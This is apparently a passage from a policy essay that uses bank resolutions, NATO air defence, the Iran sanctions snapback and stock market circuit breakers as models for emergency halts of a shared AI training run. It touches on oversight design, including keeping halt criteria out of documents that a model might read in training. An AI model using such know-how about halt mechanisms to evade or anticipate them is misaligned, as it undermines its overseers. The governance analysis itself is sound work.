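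As with OpenAI's agents, the decision time depends on which warning counts as the first. Banco Popular announced a loss of about €3.5 billion in February, and its liquid assets fell below the legal minimum on 12 May, 26 days before the sale. The authorities did not need to close the bank at either point. They used the time to prepare, so only the last few steps were left when it ran out of cash.

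A leak probably shortened the time available. On 31 May Reuters reported that an EU watchdog had warned officials that the bank might have to be wound down. The Board disputed the report, but the ECB later gave particular weight to the deposits lost after it appeared. Leaked preparations for an AI halt could do similar damage. A host government planning to seize the project might disconnect the switches as soon as it learned that the other founders were preparing to use them. The founders could reduce this risk by rehearsing halts regularly, so that preparations would not reveal much.

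### Sberbank: buying time with a payment freeze

Sberbank Europe was an Austrian bank owned by Russia's state-controlled Sberbank, with subsidiaries in Croatia, Slovenia and elsewhere. Customers withdrew large sums after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and this time the authorities had no buyer ready.

The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) gives the timetable for the Croatian subsidiary. On the morning of Sunday, 27 February, the parent bank emailed the authorities to warn that it would probably soon be unable to pay its debts. That afternoon, the ECB found that the Croatian bank was failing or likely to fail. By early evening the Board had ordered a freeze on the Croatian bank's payments, which Croatia's central bank imposed from 00:01 on Monday to 23:59 on Tuesday.

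The authorities used those two days to contact buyers and finish a valuation. On Tuesday 1 March the Board adopted a scheme to sell the bank to a Croatian competitor, Hrvatska Poštanska Banka, for about €9.4 million, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. The Board also sold the Slovenian subsidiary but decided that resolving the Austrian parent was not in the public interest.

The EU had added this power to freeze payments in 2019, two years after Banco Popular. A freeze may last only until the end of the first business day after the day it is published. The authorities published this one at one minute past midnight on Monday, so it could last until Tuesday night. If they had published it on Sunday evening, it would have expired on Monday night.

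The freeze is a good model for a temporary AI halt. A few officials ordered it on the day the warning arrived, before anyone had decided what to do with the bank, and it had a fixed end. An AI halt would follow the same order, with the confirmation vote coming after the halt began. But every authority wanted to finish by Tuesday night, because once the freeze ended the bank would have had to pay out money it didn't have. When an AI halt lapses, the training run resumes, so a founder that wants it to resume can stall until then.

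The Russian state, which controlled the banking group, also had no vote on the Board, and nobody consulted the Austrian parent before selling its shares in the Croatian subsidiary. By contrast, the founders of a shared AI project would both own it and have a vote.

### What made the speed possible

The Board could act quickly partly because few people had to agree. Its chair and four other full-time members run it, and representatives of the national authorities concerned join them when they discuss a particular bank. They look for consensus, but if they can't reach it by a deadline the chair sets, the full-time members decide by simple majority. Spain could have argued against the sale of Banco Popular but couldn't have vetoed it. The founders of an AI project could likewise authorize a few full-time officials in advance to order a halt.

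The regulation also already defined what counted as a failure, so nobody had to debate it. The ECB was supervising both banks directly, so it knew their finances before the emergency began. The General Court notes a Spanish press report that ECB inspectors had recently spent two months examining Banco Popular.

Even so, the figures were rough. Deloitte's best estimate was that Banco Popular was worth minus €2 billion, but its scenarios ranged from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. The regulation lets the Board act on a provisional valuation when time is short, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) explains. Custodians could adopt the same rule for AI, so that a provisional reading of an alarming test would be enough to stop a training run for a few days, though it would be a weaker basis for stopping one for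 a year.

The Board did not always follow the plans written in advance. In December 2016, six months before Banco Popular failed, it adopted a plan whose preferred option was a bail-in, in which investors' losses recapitalise the bank and no buyer is needed. When the bank failed, the Board sold it instead. The Board's decision on Sberbank's Croatian subsidiary also differed from the plan for that group. The plans were probably useful mainly because officials had learned, in writing them, how each bank worked and which of its services had to continue.

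Training runs don't close for the weekend as banks do, so a halt can't wait until then. A halt is also simpler than a bank resolution because nobody has to find a buyer or value anything before the chips stop. Selling Banco Popular took up much of the night, but the Board needed only two hours to turn Santander's bid into a resolution scheme, and the Commission approved it in little more than an hour.

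### Lawsuits after the fact

Resolution decisions take effect before the people who lose money can contest them. The former owner of Sberbank's Croatian subsidiary complained that nobody had heard its side, even though it had been easy to identify and available at short notice. The General Court cited earlier rulings that the need for immediate action can justify limiting the right to a hearing.

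Investors in Banco Popular have been in court for most of the time since its sale. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022) reports that the General Court dismissed five of their cases in full on 1 June 2022. *EU court upholds anti-bailout banking rules for Spain's Banco Popular* (Schickler, 2023) reports that the court ruled against investors again in November 2023. The lawsuits didn't delay the sale, because suing over an EU decision doesn't suspend it unless a court orders otherwise.

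The regulation also allows shareholders and creditors to be compensated without reversing the resolution. Afterwards, an independent valuer assesses whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and the bank-financed fund can pay them any difference. An AI project could similarly compensate founders for the cost of a false halt, which would make them less inclined to resist one at the time.

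Some consequences took years to appear. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who had sued Banco Popular before its resolution could enforce their claims against Santander (*Banco Popular*, 2025). Future buyers may be warier of taking over a failing bank overnight.

### The Meroni limit on delegation

The Commission's endorsement took little over an hour, but without it the scheme would have had no legal force. The reason is a 1958 judgment. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let outside bodies run its scrap metal subsidies, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it had to pay. The court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria. Delegating broad discretion to make policy would transfer responsibility to a body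 the treaties never put in charge.

The Community's executive could refuse to approve the outside bodies' decisions, but that was not enough either. Article 18 therefore lets the Commission and the Council replace the Board's judgement on discretionary points with their own, and the Board must rewrite the scheme to match.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this doctrine to Banco Popular in June 2024. It held that the Board's scheme became binding only when the Commission endorsed it, whereas the General Court had treated the scheme as binding in itself. The Commission must therefore answer for the scheme in court. Shareholders have to challenge the endorsement, but they may argue in that case that the scheme was unlawful.

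The ruling also means that the Commission has to explicitly endorse a scheme, whereas the Council can let one through by doing nothing. The regulation requires the Commission to answer within 24 hours but doesn't specify what happens if it fails to. In principle, the Commission could hold up a scheme by staying silent, although it would be breaking the law.

The Single Resolution Board needs no endorsement when it decides not to resolve a bank. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed measures against ABLV, a Latvian bank it linked to money laundering, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB found that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest and left ABLV to be wound up under national law. ABLV argued that the Board lacked the power to decide this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's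 *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument in December 2025, because a decision not to resolve a bank involves less discretion than a decision to resolve one, commits no money and imposes no concrete measures.

EU law thus requires more approval for acting than for declining to act. An emergency AI halt would need the opposite. One official could stop a training run, but several governments would have to agree before it restarted or stayed stopped for long. Governments outside the EU are not bound by *Meroni*, but they would probably also hesitate to give an agency broad discretion over something so valuable. They might accept an official who could stop a run only in response to a short list of measurable signs, and only for a few days at a time.

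### A fast power that often goes unused

Sixteen days after the sale of Banco Popular, the ECB found that two banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were failing or likely to fail. The Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest, which allowed Italy to wind them up under its own law. The government provided about €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees, and Intesa Sanpaolo bought the healthy parts for €1. The Board's decision suited the Italian government, which wanted to spare small savers who had bought the banks' bonds. Taxpayers bore costs that the EU procedure would have imposed on investors first.

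In a regulation of 30 March 2026 amending the 2014 rules, the European Parliament and Council (2026) acknowledged that authorities seldom use resolution and typically handle the failures of certain smaller and medium-sized banks with national measures and taxpayers' money. They blamed poor incentives, including easier access to funding outside resolution and the wide discretion in the public interest test.

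The amendments should also make the procedure faster. The ECB must warn the Board earlier when a bank is deteriorating, and the Board may start looking for a buyer without waiting for the supervisor to try other remedies. The Board may also adopt a scheme before the Commission has finished checking whether any state aid is lawful, though the scheme still depends on the Commission's approval. The Commission proposed these changes in April 2023, and the EU took almost three years to agree on them.

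The new public interest test matters more for whether anyone uses the power. If ordinary insolvency would put any of the aims of resolution at risk, the Board may refuse to act only if insolvency would still achieve those aims more effectively. Officials who want to leave a bank to national law must therefore show that insolvency is better. The founders of an AI project might be just as tempted to avoid a costly halt, perhaps by ordering more tests while training continued. They could guard against this by making a stop the default once an agreed warning sign appeared, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule.

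## NATO air defence: authority delegated before the attack

European officials had a night to sell Banco Popular, but an intruding jet can cross a small country in minutes, which leaves governments no time to confer. Every member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, can veto the alliance's decisions, so the members agree in advance who may open fire and when.

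### Consensus and the silence procedure

NATO's main political body is the North Atlantic Council, where each member has a seat. The alliance's founding treaty doesn't mention a consensus rule, but according to the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016), members have followed one since the treaty was signed in 1949.

The Council takes no formal votes. A proposal passes if no government states an objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*. Greece was uncomfortable with going to war over Kosovo in 1999, but it did not object because it knew its allies wanted to act against Serbia.

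NATO can apply the same rule in writing, through a silence procedure like the one Bahrain used for its Hormuz drafts at the UN. A member that objects before the deadline "breaks silence" and blocks the proposal. A government can stay silent to let through a measure it would not want to vote for in public, and an absent minister can't hold up the decision.

### What governments hand over in advance

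NATO's air defence policy, adopted in February 2025, describes a round-the-clock system in which "national authority to defend Allies is assigned to NATO on a permanent basis" (NATO, 2025). Senior commanders set the direction and allocate aircraft and missiles, and lower levels of command carry out the defence.

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is always an American general, is responsible for NATO air defence. Under SACEUR, three operations centres in Spain, Germany and Norway monitor up to 30,000 flights a day. According to NATO, when an aircraft has to be intercepted, the centre for that region decides which base will send jets. The centres' areas overlap, so one can take over from another. The staff who receive a warning are therefore already at work and already have the power to respond, which removes most of the time that nine custodians would spend being notified and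 convening.

Rules of engagement set out when forces may use weapons. For NATO missions, the Council agrees on these rules unanimously and SACEUR carries them out, according to RFE/RL (2025). Outside such missions, each country decides how to defend its own airspace. The rules are confidential, but they generally progress from radio warnings and escort to force as a last resort. NATO doesn't publish its standing defence plans either. Lauterbach (2026) names "Standing Air and Missile Defense Plans" as the basis for a later operation under SACEUR but doesn't describe their contents.

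Secrecy is useful here because a pilot who knew the exact limits could fly just inside them. The founders of an AI project would have a similar reason to keep some halt criteria out of public documents, which a model might read in training. But they would still have to share the criteria with one another, so a founder planning a seizure would know what to avoid.

Governments can also attach reservations, called caveats, to the forces they lend. United24 Media's *NATO could soon let allies shoot down Russian jets without warning* cites a report that Italy and Spain require pilots to identify a target by sight, while other countries accept radar data. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said such differences make things complicated "when things get tough" and backed SACEUR's effort to get one set of rules (Euronews, 2025). Governments keep ultimate command of their forces and can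 withdraw them.

Each government can therefore use its veto while the members are writing the rules, and can limit what its own aircraft will do, but it cannot insist on a Council vote while a drone is in the air. An AI project could also restrict vetoes to the rule-writing stage, but limits set by individual members would do more damage there. Another ally's jet can often replace one that isn't allowed to fire, whereas nobody else can switch off a founding member's data centres. If the US reserved the right to confirm every halt order first, half the computing in Forethought's design could keep running while the other members waited for that confirmation.

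### The night of 9–10 September 2025

Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down. A NATO spokesman quoted in AFP's *NATO says its air defences helped counter drones in Polish airspace* (2025) said this was the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace. Most of the clock times below come from Prime Minister Donald Tusk's account to parliament, as LaPresse (2025) reported it.

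| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 September, 22:06 | The Polish army picks up the first signs of the attack on Ukraine |
| About 23:30 | The first drone enters Poland |
| 10 September, about 06:30 | Poland records the last of 19 violations |
| 06:38 or 06:45 | A jet shoots down the last drone (official accounts differ) |
| Later that morning | The North Atlantic Council meets |

On the Polish side, authority lay with the operational commander, General Maciej Klisz, who guards the country's airspace on the defence minister's behalf. The minister had just arrived in London and stayed in contact with Klisz, who decided to activate all available forces, according to the Polish government's *Deputy Prime Minister W. Kosiniak-Kamysz* (2025).

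General Wiesław Kukuła, the chief of the general staff, said that the pilots "already had consent" to destroy anything that threatened Poland. Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones* (2025) reports his account that Klisz set priorities in the operations centre and the politicians present "did not interfere". Belarus, Russia's ally, also warned Poland that drones were coming. Poland sent back data on objects heading for Belarus, so even hostile governments may share warnings when they lose little by doing so.

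It is less clear who authorised the Dutch pilots to fire. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025) places them within NATO's air defences, and Tusk called the night a NATO operation. About a week earlier, NATO's centre at Uedem in Germany had sent up two of the Dutch jets in Poland. But neither the Dutch nor the Polish government has published the orders, and that December Brekelmans put the substance of his letter to the Dutch parliament about the deployment in a confidential annex.

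The time of the first shot is also not public, so outsiders cannot work out how long it took to decide to fire on a single drone. The engagement lasted about seven hours from the first violation to the last shot, and it was over before the Council met. By then Poland had asked for talks under Article 4 of the treaty, which allows for them when a member feels threatened. Secretary General Mark Rutte said that the allies had expressed solidarity and denounced Russia's behaviour (NATO, 2025). Two days later, NATO's leaders announced a reinforcement of the eastern flank.

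Delegating authority before the attack did not stop most of the drones. The Polish military confirmed that three were shot down, and Klisz later counted 23 objects that had crossed the border. Van den Berg and Stijnman (2025) note in *Testing the Threshold* that one Polish missile possibly misfired and hit a house.

Nine days after the drone incursion, three armed Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Swedish, Finnish and Italian jets escorted them out without firing. At a press conference on 23 September (NATO, 2025), Rutte said that commanders decide in real time whether to fire, weighing the intruder's intent, its weapons and the danger to people below, and that in this case they had seen no immediate threat. He declined to answer when a journalist asked whether common rules bound Poland, whose foreign minister had threatened to shoot down any intruder.

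### New rules in 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so allies have patrolled their skies since 2004. The patrols first fired on 19 May 2026. A drone entered Estonia at about noon, and a Romanian jet destroyed it at 12:14, DW reported. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said "we decided that we need to take it down", and Romania's defence ministry said the pilots went through an approval procedure before firing. A French jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June.

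In July, NATO's leaders agreed to turn the patrols into an air defence mission, which began on 1 August. Commanders no longer have to consult politicians before shooting down a drone, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Pevkur said the main change was in the authority given to SACEUR and the pilots, but that he could not go into details. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* adds that countries may still restrict how their own jets are used, and that responsibility for a mistaken shot now falls on NATO's commanders instead of a national government.

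The best-documented engagement since then was over Lithuania on 15 September. The military detected a drone at around midnight, and Italian jets shot it down at about 00:20, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026). A Lithuanian official said the drone was in the country for about half an hour. NATO's air command confirmed that Uedem had coordinated the operation, as Lrytas' *Numušus droną Lietuvoje* (2026) reported.

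So the interception took roughly 14 minutes under the old rules and 20 or 30 under the new ones. The slower time doesn't show that the reform failed, because the Estonian military had been tracking its drone before it crossed the border and the Romanian jets were already in the air, whereas the Italians took off at night. But the times suggest that political approval was not always the slowest step, since forces still have to find the target, reach it and check what is on the ground below.

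The officers did not need to know who had sent the drone. Italy's defence minister said it "most probably" came from Russia, but Lithuanian officials had not established its origin. Sytas (2026), in *Italian NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania*, reports that the drones the mission shot down in May, June and August were stray Ukrainian ones, so none was an attack on NATO. Shooting them down was still reasonable, because a stray drone can carry explosives and has nobody on board. Mistakenly shooting down a Russian fighter could kill its crew and start a war, which helps explain why commanders escorted the three Russian fighters over Estonia.

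By the same reasoning, an AI project could let a duty officer pause a run but leave anything irreversible, such as destroying chips or deleting weights, to the founders.

### When the Council has to decide afresh

The Council can also act quickly without delegated authority if all members agree. On the evening of 12 September 2001, about 30 hours after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, it stated that Article 5 would apply if the attack turned out to have been directed from abroad. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

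The allies treated the condition as met only after the US presented its evidence on 2 October. Two days later they agreed on eight measures, including wider intelligence sharing and access to airfields. The Council had taken about a day to declare a principle and 22 days to agree on practical help, even though the country attacked was the alliance's most powerful member.

Getting NATO's help for Turkey was harder in 2003. The US was preparing to invade Iraq, and in January it asked NATO to start planning defensive aid for Turkey, Iraq's neighbour, in case Iraq retaliated. The aid would include surveillance aircraft, anti-missile batteries and protection against chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Belgium resisted, arguing that such planning would treat war as inevitable while diplomacy was still under way.

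Secretary General George Robertson put the proposal under the silence procedure on 6 February, meaning it would pass unless a member objected by the morning of 10 February. The three governments objected. Turkey then asked for consultations under Article 4, and the Council talked for days without reaching agreement.

Robertson finally moved the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. This removed the French veto, but Germany and Belgium still had to be persuaded. The committee agreed on 16 February, about a month after the American request. NATO abolished the committee in 2010, so this route no longer exists.

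The founders of an AI project couldn't count on having a committee that happened to exclude the government objecting to a halt. NATO failed for a month to reach consensus on planning the defence of Turkey, an ally, so consensus is a poor rule for deciding in an emergency whether to stop a valuable training run.

### Why members accept the delegation

Air defence is unusually easy to delegate because radar shows allies the same intruder, trained crews are on duty at all hours, and the permitted response is narrow. The pilots over Lithuania were authorised to destroy the drone, but not to bomb the place it came from.

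An AI project could copy much of this. Staff from several countries could keep watch in a permanent operations centre. If they saw a clear warning sign, such as a lost connection to a data centre, they would have the power to order a short pause but nothing more.

A joint arrangement for halting AI training could not reproduce the outside attacker that NATO is built to face. NATO's governments lend their forces to a common commander because they expect the commander to use them against a country outside the alliance. The alliance has no comparable arrangement for conflicts between its own members. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government, NATO did not stop it. Greece withdrew from the alliance's military command in protest and did not return until 1980.

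A halt would always be directed against the founders' own project and, if one founder tried to seize the project, against that founder too. This could be awkward if the project copied NATO and put an American general in command. If the American government tried to take over a training run, that general would decide whether to stop it.

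## The Iran sanctions snapback: a trigger that no veto could block

NATO's members get around their vetoes by giving a commander authority before an emergency. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead changed what would happen if the UN Security Council failed to agree.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran concluded it on 14 July 2015 with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Within a week, the Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The resolution provided for UN sanctions to end, but it also included a way to bring them back, known as the snapback. The snapback was a standing trigger, a rule under which a defined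 act brings a consequence into force unless members decide otherwise by a deadline.

### Paragraphs 11 and 12

Under paragraph 11, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submitted a draft within ten days of the notice, the Council's president had to do so.

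Under paragraph 12, if the Council did not adopt such a resolution, six earlier resolutions on Iran would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Russia or China could normally veto a resolution imposing sanctions. Under paragraph 11, however, the Council would vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto could not stop them from returning. They would return unless the Council agreed by the deadline to keep them lifted, even if it never held a vote.

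The trigger gave permanent members of the Security Council the most power. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China could each give notice and then veto the draft, so any one of them could restore the sanctions against the wishes of the other fourteen members. Germany could also give notice, but it had no veto. If it had done so and no permanent member had vetoed the draft, nine votes would have kept the sanctions lifted. Iran also had the formal right to give notice, although the sanctions it could restore were those against itself.

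### Why the negotiators wanted it

Western governments wanted to be able to undo the sanctions relief if Iran cheated. They had needed several years to get the original sanctions through the Council, and they could not count on Russia and China to vote for sanctions again. With the snapback, they did not have to persuade anyone that Iran had broken the deal.

Russia and China temporarily gave up their vetoes on this one question. The resolution and its trigger were due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was formally adopted. The resolution also gave some protection to contracts that companies signed with Iran before any return of sanctions.

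Iran had its own deterrent. It stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Triggering the snapback would therefore probably destroy the deal, which made the snapback more useful as a threat than as a routine penalty.

### August 2020: a notice that most members refused to recognise

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On 20 August, six days after that defeat, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice under paragraph 11.

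In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, argued that a country that had left the deal could still use its trigger. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and only a new resolution could change that list. The drafters did not limit the right to states "currently" participating. They evidently knew how to narrow it, because paragraph 11 uses the words "participant State", which exclude the European Union, a listed participant that isn't a state. Craft also argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement separate from the resolution, so the United States kept all its rights under the resolution when it left the deal.

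Britain, France and Germany replied that the United States had "ceased to be a JCPOA participant in 2018" and that its notice was "incapable of having legal effect", the Arms Control Association reported. Russia added that a country that violated the resolution forfeited the right to use it. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to the Council's president to oppose the American move.

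The American reading fits the resolution's wording better than the number of objectors suggests. But it would let a country leave an agreement and still use the penalty for breaking it, which the other participants probably did not intend. The resolution did not appoint anyone to choose between the two readings.

In practice the choice fell to the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador. On 25 August he told members that there was no consensus. The Russian Federation's *Letter dated 20 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020) quotes him as saying that he was "not in the position to take further action". The Council therefore never voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. If the notice was valid, the lack of a vote was enough to restore the sanctions, so the other members could prevent that only by denying that the notice was valid.

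The United States declared on 20 September that the sanctions were back in force. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already told the Council that he would do nothing to apply them because their status was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*. Most governments carried on as before. In February 2021 the new Biden administration withdrew the American letters, VOA reported.

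### August 2025: the trigger works

By 2025 Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for about six years. Britain, France and Germany had held back from using the snapback while they tried to revive the deal. In July 2025 they offered to postpone the snapback's expiry on three conditions, listed by the German Federal Foreign Office. Iran had to resume talks with the United States, meet its obligations to nuclear inspectors and address its stock of highly enriched uranium. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) explains that the two sides failed to agree on an extension before the October expiry date.

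The three governments gave notice on 28 August in a letter that the UN published as *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025). Each acted "individually" as a participant, so a successful challenge to one country's standing would have left the other two notices in place.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany give notice |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, submits the required draft to keep sanctions lifted |
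| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months fails by the same count |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The 30 days end and the sanctions return |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 would have expired |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, while Guyana and South Korea abstained. Each draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto.

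The 30 days gave diplomats time to bargain. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia argued that this was serious progress and the Council should allow more time. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the French delegate objected that Iran still would not disclose where it was keeping 450 kg of enriched uranium. The threat of sanctions may have helped produce the Cairo agreement, but Iran cancelled it in November, after the sanctions had returned and the IAEA's Board had passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

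The snapback took 30 days to restore sanctions, but about six years passed between Iran's first breaches and the sanctions' return. Governments hesitated to use a trigger that would probably work only once and would end the deal. The expiry date forced them to decide whether to use it, much as the automatic renewal of CERN's agreement with Russia forced a decision there.

### Objections to the 2025 notice

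The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notice unlawful on the day it was sent, because the three governments had bypassed the deal's dispute procedure. Russia made the same objection (Security Council Report, 2025). Under the dispute procedure, a complaint went to a joint commission and could then go to foreign ministers or a small advisory board. The process took about five weeks.

Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution's text supports this, because it only "encourages" participants to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. The three governments had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, without settling anything. Britain relied on the literal wording, as the United States had in 2020,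 but unlike the United States, it had not left the deal.

Russia also called the three governments "chronic violators" of the deal. They had, for example, kept some sanctions that the deal would have ended in October 2023. China put most of the blame on the United States for leaving the deal. France answered that Iran had chosen to break its commitments since 2019, as the IAEA's reports documented. These arguments depend on whether a party that has broken an agreement may still enforce it, which the resolution doesn't address.

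Russia also holds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council then finished dealing with Iran's nuclear programme, Anadolu Agency reports. Britain maintains that the snapback was complete three weeks earlier and that six resolutions are back in force, according to a 2026 United Nations transcript. Under paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231, the resolution does not expire in October if the old sanctions have already returned, so Russia's argument works only if the August notice was invalid.

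The 2025 notice had much more support than the American notice of 2020, which thirteen Council members rejected. In 2025 nine members voted against keeping the sanctions lifted. Guterres treated the 2025 snapback as effective and proposed members for the panel of experts that it revived. But Russia's ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and no court has ruled on whether it took effect.

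### How far states have applied the sanctions

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other things. The European Union brought back its own matching sanctions within two days. Turkey, a neighbour that trades heavily with Iran, froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list. Iran, Russia and China treat the measures as void.

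It is hard to establish how well other governments have complied, because the panel of experts that should have reported on this never started work. The Council has to approve the experts by consensus, and it still had not done so when the veto of September 2026 ended the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

The committee that oversees the sanctions has no fixed term, so Russia and China could not end it by vetoing a renewal. Instead, they argued in a joint statement in March 2026 that the Council could not re-establish the committee or its panel, as reported in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. That month they also blocked the Council's programme of work to stop the committee from giving a briefing, as Russia acknowledged in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations.

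In August, Council members still had not agreed on who would lead the Council's committees that year. Massoud (2026) attributed this record delay to the Iran dispute in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. The sanctions committee was still paralysed in September when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council, according to Kossaify (2026) in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

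By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). One precedent is the monitoring team that a group of governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in 2024. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) names France, Germany, Britain and the United States as possible members of a similar team for Iran.

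The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance, and the IAEA still cannot account for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium it last recorded. Iran had already restricted inspections before August 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked it again in February 2026, so the snapback is not solely to blame. But restoring the legal force of the sanctions gave the Council no new way to get inspectors into the sites.

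### What a similar trigger would do in an AI project

The founders of a shared AI project could adopt the same default, so that a training run would stop after one founder gave notice unless the others voted to continue. No founder could then veto the halt. But in Forethought's design the United States would have more than half the votes, so it could cancel any halt by itself if continuing required only a simple majority. If continuing required two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, the United States could keep the run stopped by voting no, and so could any four founders together.

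The snapback similarly changed whose veto mattered. Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but lifting them now requires a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. A founding country with an equivalent power could veto continued AI training.

Thirty days is far too long for an AI emergency that unfolds within hours or days. A shorter waiting period would help, but the bigger problem is that restrictions start only after the wait. Iran kept its sanctions relief throughout the 30 days, and under the same rule a training run would continue while the founders argued. An AI trigger would have to stop the chips before the founders debate, like the payment freeze on Sberbank's Croatian subsidiary.

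The 2020 dispute could easily recur if a founder gave notice after leaving the project, or while suspended from it, and the others refused to recognise the notice. The treaty could limit the trigger to current members and name an official to rule within hours on whether a notice is valid. The run would stay stopped until the official ruled. A low standard of proof would also help. In Iran's case, the clock could start without the Council agreeing that Iran had broken the deal.

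A halt needs far fewer governments to cooperate than UN sanctions do, because only those that host the data centres have to carry it out. But one large host could defeat it by declaring the notice invalid and leaving its chips on, much as Russia and China have rejected the snapback notice and refused to enforce the sanctions. Operators would need instructions to stop when they receive a notice, without waiting for their government's legal opinion.

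The 2015 negotiators protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the appointment of the people who would monitor them. Before the September 2025 votes, analysts cited by Security Council Report (2025) warned that Russia and China might challenge the committee and the panel. An AI project could avoid this weakness by appointing its inspectors and operators before training begins, along with deputies who take over automatically if the founders cannot agree on replacements.

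## Stock market circuit breakers: automatic halts written into rules

US stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading once prices have fallen by a set amount. They trigger far faster than the 30-day snapback. Like CERN's beam dump, they are automatic, but the people they stop are competing for money, and many of them would rather continue.

### The 7, 13 and 20% rule

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The current rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m.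 close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says the halts are meant for falls so severe that there may be too few buyers for everyone who wants to sell.

An exchange that stayed open during a halt could take business from its competitors, so all US stock exchanges have adopted the same rule, with the approval of the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A shared data service checks the index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the halt begins without a vote. The service alerts the exchanges, and each sends out halt messages for the stocks listed on it, which then stop trading everywhere.

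The thresholds took decades to settle, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) recounts. In 1988 the exchanges set them at drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose, and by July 1996 the same point drops were falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the market hit both on 27 October 1997 and closed early after falling about 7%. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The present levels date from 2012.

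### Four halts in March 2020

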